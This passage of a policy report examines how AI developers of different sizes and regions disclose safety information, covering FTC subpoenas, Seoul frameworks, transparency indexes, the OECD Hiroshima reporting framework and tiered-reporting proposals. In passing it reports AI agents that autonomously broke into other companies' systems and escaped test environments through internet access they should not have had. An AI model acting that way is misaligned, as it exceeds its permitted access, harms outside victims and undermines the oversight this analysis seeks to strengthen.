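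The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, can demand the documents that former employees leave behind. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the commission confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, after Axios had reported them. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered security failures, safeguards, privacy and marketing. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other, unnamed companies.

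The commission's powers cover unfair and deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told its customers with the company's internal records, which scorecards and newspapers cannot do. But the commission has said little about the inquiry, and the public may learn the findings only if it brings a case. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that seems more interested in the industry's leadership than in regulating it.

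### Late discovery and prompt disclosure

| Episode | Who knew first | How long before the public knew | Who brought it out | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face | Hugging Face knew of the break-in, OpenAI of the earlier signs | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face's own records; a review by two non-profits |
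| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | About 3 months for the April incident, 8 for the January one | Anthropic | One transcript |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unknown | The press, with OpenAI's help | Almost nothing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon, then the government | Same day for the order, 18 days for Anthropic's full explanation | Anthropic | Very little |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI and the government | About a day after staff | The press | Very little |
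| Lattice results | Anthropic, then chosen cryptographers and the government | 14 days after the cryptographers | Anthropic, after rumours | The proofs |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | The commission and the companies | Days | The press | That the demands exist |

Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins came before Anthropic knew about them. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, but took about three months to find the April one. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Legal deadlines run only from discovery, so shortening them would have made little difference here, but better monitoring would have reduced the delay.

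Companies also seldom looked for problems until something outside the company prompted them. For Anthropic, the prompts were OpenAI's announcement and METR's review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

### The penalty for candour

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face said they believed their incident might be the first publicly disclosed case of an AI model independently breaking into another company during a controlled test, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026). The qualification "publicly disclosed" turned out to be important, because an Anthropic model had done much the same in January. Other early cases may have gone unnoticed, or a company may have found them and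 not disclosed them. The known cases therefore cannot show how common such incidents are, whether they are becoming more frequent, or which company has had the most.

A company that searches harder for problems will also tend to look worse. Anthropic's July search found six test runs, about one in 23,500 of those searched, in which a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic has also volunteered that it found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using in the spring, and that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. A competitor that never checked its test runs or training environments could truthfully say that it knew of no such problems.

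Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic have since been used against them. In its lawsuit, California cites the number of times OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents, and the Federal Trade Commission sent its first known subpoenas to two companies that had published detailed accounts of their failures. Anthropic warned investors that it might face disproportionate scrutiny.

Some of this is a penalty for the incidents themselves. OpenAI would probably have faced lawsuits even if it had published less, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and was investigating it. Anthropic had more to lose by disclosing, because the victims it contacted had not known they were affected.

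Candour can also earn a company some credit. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading its August risk report, even though it revealed some alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Most readers will not read the report's 186 pages to reach such a judgement, and they will remember a headline about a hacking model much more easily.

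Regulators could reduce the penalty by asking every developer which tests it searched, over what period and by what method, and what it found. Casar put some of these questions to Anthropic. If all companies had to answer them, a company that reported no incidents would also have to say whether it had looked for any.

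## What smaller companies and companies outside the United States disclose

Large American developers made almost all the disclosures in those episodes. Smaller firms and companies in other countries attract fewer reviewers and reporters, so the best evidence about them comes from cases where many companies received the same request. The three cases are a promise to publish a safety framework, a list of questions from the G7, and the transparency scorecards.

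### The promise at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, stating the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

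Nine of the 16 were American. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Zhipu AI (China, now called Z.ai), and G42 and the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

Twelve of these 20 have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table separates them by size and region.

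| | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies and institutes | 8 of 9 (all except IBM) | 2 of 4 (G42 and Naver, but not Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute) |
| Start-ups with far less revenue than the leaders | 1 of 2 (Magic, but not Inflection AI) | 1 of 5 (Cohere, but not 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral or Z.ai) |

Both size and region seem to matter. Large companies published frameworks more often than start-ups, and American companies more often than others of similar size. But the groups are so small that a single new framework from Mistral would double the figure for start-ups outside the United States.

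The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR lists both separately because IBM's does not deal specifically with severe risks and Samsung's covers only on-device AI. The list has no date, so it may lack frameworks from 2026. Some companies published late. For example, an earlier copy of METR's list includes Nvidia among those that had published nothing.

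### Four frameworks from outside the leading group

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of a model's parameters against theft, and conditions for stopping development. Six have all nine. Five of these belong to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the sixth to G42.

| Company | Elements present (of 9) | Dangers it covers | What is missing |
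|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | – |
| Magic | 7 | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate on their own, biological weapons | Conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation in tests |
| Naver | 5 | Loss of control; misuse, such as for biochemical weapons | Capability thresholds; protection of parameters; conditions for halting development; full elicitation |
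| Cohere | 4 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment or development; full elicitation; timing of tests |

SpaceXAI's framework has six of the elements, one fewer than Magic's, although SpaceXAI has vastly more computing power. A small company can therefore write a fairly complete framework. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so its findings don't show whether a small company can carry out its framework. Magic, for example, promised to develop detailed tests for its four dangers before releasing frontier coding models. That promise was easy to make, but the tests would need specialists in biology and computer security.

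The thresholds in G42's framework are more specific. A model crosses one of them if it could help a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 admits that there is less research to draw on for specialised biological design tools, but says it must still develop protections for them.

Cohere's count is low partly because it has a different view of which risks matter. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said at the Seoul summit that companies should consider all possible risks but concentrate on those most likely to cause problems. Cohere sells to businesses, and its framework covers risks to them, such as insecure code. This would be more useful to a bank choosing a supplier than a threshold for pandemic agents, though a biosecurity agency would learn almost nothing from it.

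### Scores on the two indexes

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave scores out of 100 to six companies that are small, based outside the United States, or both. The last column comes from Stanford CRFM (2025).

| Company | Country | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | United States | 56 | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 75 | 66 | The company |
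| DeepSeek | China | – | 32 | The index team |
| Alibaba | China | – | 26 | The index team |
| Mistral | France | 55 | 18 | The index team |
| Midjourney | United States | – | 14 | The index team |

Writer and AI21 Labs scored higher than every large developer except IBM. Like IBM, they sell mainly to businesses and have fewer valuable secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google. A little-known supplier may also gain more from a good score, because customers who have never heard of it need a reason to trust it.

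Scores differ most clearly between companies that cooperated with the index and those that did not. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that left the work to the index team averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from new information in the companies' own reports, and the rest is probably because open companies are more willing to take part. Anthropic scored 46 points without writing a report, so a company can score fairly well from public documents alone.

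The French start-up Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell 37 points, the largest drop among companies scored in both editions. Without Mistral, the average for those companies would have fallen by about two points instead of six.

Large companies did not always score well. Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world, scored less than half as much as Writer, and Meta scored 31 points.

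The transparency index did not cover Z.ai. The AI Safety Index gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral grades in the D range for information sharing. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the questionnaire.

### Open weights and closed files

Several of these companies publish their models' parameters, or weights, and might fairly claim to be more open than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the weights are a list of numbers, and do not show which dangers the developer tested for before release, what it found, or why it decided the model was safe enough.

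The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points in the 2025 transparency index, against 35 for the other eight. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage, since the other three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged 30. On the 17 indicators about risks, safeguards and monitoring, IBM earned 16 points and Meta 3. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes a similar split in the first reports under the G7's questionnaire, where some open-weight models had thorough documentation of their training data and others did not.

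Outsiders can fill part of the gap by running their own tests, but every government or research group then has to fund work that the developer could have done once and published. Testing an open-weight model after release is also too late, because the developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The case for publishing risk tests before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. The Technology Innovation Institute told the Seoul summit that it was committed to releasing its language models openly, and METR lists it among the signatories without a framework.

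### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Companies of many sizes and from many countries have answered the same questions under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD opened a public reporting framework in February 2025.

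The first version had 39 open-ended questions in seven sections. The first four sections covered how an organisation finds and tests for risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, and how it governs itself and handles incidents. The last three covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work to benefit society. The questions were mostly about the organisation as a whole, whereas a system card describes a single model.

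Any developer or user of advanced AI could report if it was based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments) or in a country that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so Chinese companies could not have taken part.

By May 2026, there were 25 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Japanese organisations wrote nine and American ones seven, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Canada and Germany had two each, and India, Israel, South Korea, Romania and Denmark had one each. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported, as did several telecommunications companies and a few consultancies. The only South Korean report came from a school called Fayston Preparatory. Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral,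 Cohere and Naver did not report. Neither did IBM, the top scorer in the transparency index, so a missing report is weak evidence of secrecy.

The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* lists organisations from ten countries, including Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, in the 2024 trial that helped design the reporting framework. No organisation from those four countries reported in the first round.

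### How large and small respondents differed

The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sector (OECD, 2025). This would be expected if small companies mostly adapt other people's models for particular uses. But the finding is based on the organisations' own descriptions, and a company with a policy department can make an ordinary practice sound advanced.

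*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of people who work on AI and interviews with some of them. Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing, where they were technically strong, but little about governance. Some wrote something like an audit, citing many standards, to look more mature than their size suggested. Others treated the report partly as an advertisement.

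Companies that build on someone else's model could not answer questions about training data or model development because only their supplier had that information. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Better disclosure by frontier developers might have given these companies the information they lacked, which more staff would not have done.

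The biggest developers did not always give the fullest answers. Some described their institutions at length but were vague about how their policies worked in practice, and others mostly linked to documents on their own websites. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may choose to give less detail even when they could easily give more. Smaller organisations had fewer documents to link to and more often wrote out their answers.

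The length of the reports gives some idea of the effort involved. In Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions, Microsoft's report had 60 pages, Anthropic's had 10, and the one from MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees, had 22. The median was 28 pages for the seven American reports and 15 for the nine Japanese reports, although eight of the nine Japanese respondents were large companies.

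The OECD, however, counts any organisation with at least 250 employees as large, which puts AI21 Labs in the same class as Amazon. Eighteen of the 24 respondents were large, three had between 50 and 249 employees, and three had fewer than ten. No respondent had between 10 and 49, a range that includes many AI start-ups. The OECD's comparison of large and small organisations is therefore of little use for judging how a start-up with its own model differs from a frontier developer.

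### Three weaknesses of the first round

Few people knew much about the framework. About half of the 110 respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of it but did not know it in detail. The survey covered people already involved with AI, so awareness among ordinary start-ups was probably lower. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force behind the framework, which knew it well, fewer than half submitted a report.

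The answers were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular systems, and one wrote mainly about its models. Many questions were in effect about whether the organisation did something, so a general yes was enough to answer them. For example, companies wrote that they had privacy policies but did not explain how they kept personal details out of training data. Few gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

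The most serious weakness is that nobody checks whether the reports are true. The OECD confirms that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. But it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may remove one that turns out to have acted differently from what it reported. Since no one is responsible for checking, the threat of removal probably worries few companies.

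The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that respondents strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The lawsuits and subpoenas that followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic make this fear reasonable. But if readers cannot tell a good report from a poor one, a careful company gets little reward for its work. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

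### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI get questions suited to their role, which should help companies that could not answer for their suppliers. The OECD also added questions about AI agents. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the changes were meant to encourage small companies with fewer resources. The French trade publication called the first year's results modest.

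By the launch, more than 50 organisations, including Cohere, Mistral and Infosys, had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). Organisations had submitted 31 reports by the end of September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. That is more than the 19 submitted in the first three months of the original version, but it is a little over half the number of pledges, and some of the 31 may come from organisations that had not pledged. The OECD has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

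The shorter, simpler form may not be the only reason for the increase. Encouragement from a company's own government seems to matter at least as much. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, the launch took place in Paris, and many of the companies that pledged are small French ones. Japan, where the process began, supplied more than a third of the first 25 reports.

The new reports allow some comparisons that the old ones did not. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those described specific ways of finding the risks that agents bring. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that the agent can reach. One of the eight, a company with fewer than ten employees, checks what each AI tool could do without a human acting. Such checks matter because the agents that broke out of tests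 at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 caused trouble through an internet connection they should not have had.

Tick-boxes make companies' claims easier to count but don't show whether they are true. The OECD's documents for the new version still rule out checking the substance of those claims.

### What Chinese companies file and what they publish

Chinese companies disclose a good deal to the state that the public never sees. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

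Besides a form, the file contains the company's own security assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. A technical standard from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets out what the tests must cover. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

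Under the 2023 rules, regulators can also require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to require this of the developers that report to it.

The public sees very little of this. The regulator and its provincial offices publish lists of the services that have completed the process, with each company's name and the date. A separate register gives short descriptions of algorithms. The public can learn that a chatbot passed, but not its score or where it did badly.

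An index that relies on public documents therefore gives Chinese companies almost no credit for what they file with the government. DeepSeek's 32 points reflect what a researcher or customer can learn about its model, which the index is designed to measure, but they are a poor guide to what the Chinese government knows.

Even a reader with the complete file might learn little about catastrophic risk, though. The standard lists 31 risks, and most concern the content of answers, such as material that threatens the state, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding security flaws. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a company does not have to file anything for a model it uses only internally.

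Most of what Chinese companies choose to publish is technical. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights and papers explaining how they trained their models, and DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025 came with safety tests. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments covering testing, data security and transparency. But the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, are all on METR's list of companies without a framework, although Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at Seoul that it was "imperative" to give priority to strong safety measures.

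### Other regions

Many Japanese companies take part, but they mostly describe general management practices. Most of the nine Japanese respondents in the first Hiroshima round were telecommunications, electronics or internet groups, such as NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten. Preferred Networks and ABEJA, which specialise in AI, most resemble the smaller developers in other countries. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications and IT services firms tended to fit AI into their existing committees and security procedures, and said little about the risks of frontier models. No Japanese company signed the Seoul commitments.

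South Korea has the opposite pattern. Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, but neither joined the first round of Hiroshima reporting. LG, whose research arm also builds notable models, is in neither list and neither index. The government may now receive more information, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to manage the models' risks and report to the science ministry on how they do so.

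The Indian company Infosys submitted the twenty-fifth Hiroshima report. It is mainly an IT services company, and its report gives little information about what Indian model developers do. None of the Indian start-ups that train their own language models signed at Seoul, reported in the first Hiroshima round or received a score from either index. G42's framework is the only one from a Seoul signatory in the Gulf, and no Saudi company appears in any of these lists.

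No company from Africa or Latin America is among the 20 Seoul signatories, the first 25 Hiroshima respondents or the companies in the two indexes. Companies in Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico were eligible to answer the Hiroshima questions because those countries belong to the OECD. Developers in both regions may well publish model cards or report to their own governments, but the international comparisons that other governments read contain nothing about them.

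### Cost, law and unwillingness

A company may disclose little because it cannot afford to disclose more, because its country's law requires it to report the information elsewhere, or because it prefers to keep the information private. Outsiders cannot see a company's reasons, but they can compare companies that are alike in some respects and different in others.

Cost is a good explanation for missing test results, but it doesn't explain missing policies well. Properly testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires experts, time and tight security, which a start-up may be unable to pay for. Describing existing practices takes only staff time, and a Romanian company with fewer than ten people produced a 22-page description. Publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model could take just an afternoon, yet of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only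 Anthropic and, in part, SpaceXAI had done so. Small firms still have some grounds to complain about cost. Economic models of disclosure predict that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a company with less to gain, so a start-up's failure to disclose is weaker evidence of bad practice than Meta's.

Laws and contracts affect who receives a company's information. Chinese companies file with the internet regulator. Mistral has signed the European Code of Practice, whose signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so European officials may hold a document that METR could not count. The OECD found that companies selling to other businesses often give information about risks privately to their clients. A company that scores low on public disclosure may therefore have given substantial information to regulators or clients. But Mistral and Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a framework,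 and a confidential filing does not fulfil that promise. European and Chinese rules do not prevent companies from publishing their own frameworks.

A company is most likely unwilling to disclose if it has done so before and stopped, or if a similar company under the same law discloses more. Mistral wrote a transparency report in 2024, so it could presumably have written another in 2025. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese developers of open-weight models with modest revenue, but only Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questions. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both well-funded organisations in Abu Dhabi, but only G42 published a framework.

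These pairs are suggestive at best, because companies differ in ways that no list records. DeepSeek, for example, may have no one assigned to answer foreign questionnaires, in which case cost would partly explain its silence after all. Individual reluctance also doesn't fully explain the Chinese companies' uniform record on frameworks. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later, all failed to publish one, while at least one signatory each in Canada, South Korea and the Emirates did. The Chinese companies may see little point in writing for foreign readers when the regulator that can close their service asks for something else.

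## Ways to include smaller and regionally diverse companies

A company outside the leading group can take part by reporting on its own systems, speaking in the meetings where developers brief governments, or both. Some companies may have good reason to do only one. For example, a ten-person firm that adapts another company's model has little of its own to report, but it may know better than ministers which facts its supplier leaves out.

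### Arguments for and against

The main reason to ask smaller developers for reports is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. Open-weight models like Z.ai's are only months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so much of what worries governments about the closed models may apply to freely downloadable ones by next summer.

Companies in other regions also serve different users and see different harms. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a firm with Swahili-speaking customers is likely to find out first.

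One argument against asking small firms to publish reports is cost, since a thorough report costs much the same whatever the size of the firm. Another is that most small firms have little to say about catastrophic risk, so thousands of thin reports could bury the few that matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* similarly warns that if "incident" is defined too broadly, the volume of incident reports hides the serious cases.

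The argument for including a wider range of companies in briefings is that their interests differ. A closed developer that tells ministers open-weight models are dangerous may be right, but it also gains if ministers restrict its competitors. An open-weight developer has the opposite incentive. Officials who hear from both can ask each to respond to the other's claims. This matters most for governments with few experts of their own. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) points out that large technology companies have more resources than some countries, so many governments in the global South negotiate with them from a weak position.

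But including more participants doesn't always bring in more views. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* observes that a varied group may all argue for the same position. It adds that when a forum can't enforce anything, the bigger participants can make the real decisions in more exclusive meetings. Officials also have limited time, and meeting firms without frontier models leaves less of it for questioning firms that have them. This objection is strong in discussions of what the most capable models can do, but much weaker in discussions of what the rules should be.

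### Three invented firms

Designs for reporting differ mainly in which companies they miss. Alder, the hypothetical developer, can show this alongside two other invented firms.

- **Alder** is American and has revenue of $6 billion. It trained Alder-5 with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it to build the next model.
- **Birch** is Brazilian, with 150 staff and revenue of $60 million. It trained Birch-2 with 4 × 10^25 operations and is about to release the weights. Birch-2 can break into computer systems about as well as Alder's best model could seven months ago, but Birch has never tested this properly.
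- **Cedar** is Kenyan, with ten staff and revenue of $700,000. It is adapting Birch-2 to answer pharmacists' questions in Swahili. The extra training has weakened the model's refusals to explain how to make poisons, and Cedar hasn't noticed.

| Design | Alder | Birch | Cedar | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report above $500 million in revenue | Full report | Nothing | Nothing | Birch-2's cyber abilities; Cedar's weakened refusals |
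| Full report above 10^25 operations | Full report | Full report | Nothing | Cedar's weakened refusals; equally able models that needed less computing power |
| Full report above a set test score | Full report | Full report, if it tests well | A short test result | Abilities that weak testing misses |
| One short form, accepted in several countries | The form | The form | The form | Whatever a firm doesn't know or misstates |
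| Testing by a public laboratory | Results for released models | Results before release | Results in Swahili | Alder's internal use; models that never reach the laboratory |
| Information sharing among companies | Trades warnings with other large developers | Warnings, if the members admit it | Warnings, if Birch passes them on | Whatever members keep to themselves; the public learns nothing |

### Tiers by revenue, compute or capability

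Under tiered disclosure, reporting duties grow with a company's size, its models' capability, or both. Revenue is a good measure of what a company can afford. If a full report costs $3 million, that is 0.05% of Alder's revenue, 5% of Birch's and more than four times Cedar's. But revenue is a poor guide to which models need close scrutiny. In this example, revenue-based tiers would exempt Cedar, even though it is about to publish something it can't withdraw.

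Computing power is closer to what matters, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, so it can plan for its duties. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover Birch-2, but the American threshold of 10^26 would not. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Birch could train its next model partly on a stronger model's answers, reach the same ability with 8 × 10^24 operations and have no duties under either threshold. A lower threshold would cover that model along with many harmless ones. It still wouldn't cover Cedar, whose extra training uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into Birch-2.

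A tier based on tested capability tracks risk most closely, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a company owes a full report if its model solves at least 40% of a set of cyber tasks. Birch's two testers get 33% in a week, but a specialist team would have got 47%. Birch then has a $3 million incentive not to hire the specialists. The design can work only if someone other than the developer runs the test that decides the tier, or at least checks how much effort went into it.

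### A short form for several countries

A small company that sells in several countries may have to document the same model separately for each one. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a minimum global baseline for documentation, covering how companies classify risks and what they disclose publicly. Countries would keep their own laws but could use shared templates to recognise each other's paperwork.

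Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a more modest version, suggested by Costa Rica and called "minimum viable interoperability", with a target date of 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House expects common test methods to help developers in less advanced countries most, because they could show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for certification under each one.

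The form should have different questions for companies in different positions, as version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire already does. Two pages would be enough for Cedar to state which model it started from, what it changed, and whether it tested the safeguards again afterwards and in which languages. The question about safeguards is the most useful, because Cedar would have to answer no and would probably then run the test. Such a question can prompt a careful company to look for a problem, but it does little about a careless one, since nobody checks the answers.

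### Testing at public expense

Publicly funded testing would help with cost and trust. A laboratory could test Birch-2 once, before release, and give the results to every government that wanted them. Camelli and de Mooij propose a common testing framework that the UN's scientific panel would develop with national regulators. They also want poorer regions to get access to computing power for research and testing, partly through a voluntary trust fund. They cite a United Nations agency's count that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

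Government testing so far favours the companies that need help least. Brookings reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing capacity, so smaller developers may eventually have a choice of testers. But if American and Chinese testers used different methods, Birch might have to satisfy both.

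A public laboratory has limits too. If testing is voluntary, Birch can release its weights without waiting for a result. Compulsory testing could delay a small company with only one product if the queue is long. The laboratory would also learn nothing about how Alder uses its models internally unless Alder gave it access.

A mixture is probably best, with a company's reporting based on capability and its payments based on revenue. Any company that releases or substantially changes a general-purpose model would fill in the short form. A public laboratory would run the screening test on models above a fairly low level of computing power, and a company would write a full report on a danger only if its model scored high on the test for that danger. Birch would therefore write a full report only on cyberattacks, and the public would pay most of the cost of testing. Cedar would repeat Birch's refusal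 tests in Swahili. This arrangement would still miss companies that never file and small models used only internally.

### Warnings between companies

Companies can also warn each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities. Members may use the information they receive only to make AI safer or more secure, for example by improving a safeguard or designing a better test. The Forum also had to create legal protections for trade secrets and make sure the exchange complied with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

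The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't say what they were, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieved. The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies and is considering how to share information with governments.

The Forum started small because it believes sharing depends on trust and on everyone contributing. Kolt and colleagues similarly wanted developers to receive safety information only if they gave some. That rule suits companies of similar size but would shut out Cedar, which has almost nothing to offer and may badly need a warning. A better rule would let members keep details of dangerous capabilities within the group while still warning any developer whose model has a flaw they know about. Birch couldn't repair copies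 of Birch-2 that people had already downloaded, but it could alert Cedar and fix the next version.

Legal protection is harder to get right. The Forum argues that joining an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. It also thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. If governments accepted both points, they might never hear about near misses. A law could instead protect only the message a company shares, not the facts in it. A regulator couldn't use Birch's warning to other companies as evidence against Birch, but Birch would still have to report the incident if the law required it.

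### How companies took part in Geneva

The United Nations now has two bodies that could hear from a wider range of companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. The Panel's members come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Panel still relies on companies for evidence about frontier models.

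The Dialogue, which doesn't negotiate agreements, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere.

A six-month consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 submissions, and companies could send written comments to it. To get a formal role at the meeting, companies had to apply by 28 May and offer a senior representative, as did all non-government participants. Others could sign up in advance to speak in the thematic sessions. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for high-level speeches on the first morning and gave everyone else, including 1,000 organisations, one hour.

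Before the meeting, Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* named three executives: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Yossi Matias of Google and Syed Quiser Ahmed of Infosys. Infosys is Indian but also very large. Microsoft can easily meet a requirement to send a senior representative because it has many, whereas Cedar would have to send its founder.

Company leaders have a more lasting place on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched the same month. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer from outside the United States, is also a member. But the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and officials can't use it to question developers about dangerous capabilities.

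Other meetings have been more exclusive. Finlay (2026), who heads Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safety, describes June's G7 summit as "a conversation between the powerful and the more powerful" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The guest list was somewhat broader than that, since France also invited Mistral and several start-ups. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, similarly complains that executives and officials in Washington make major decisions in private and voters can't hold them to account. President Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies for lunch at the White House two weeks earlier.

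### What business groups and critics wanted

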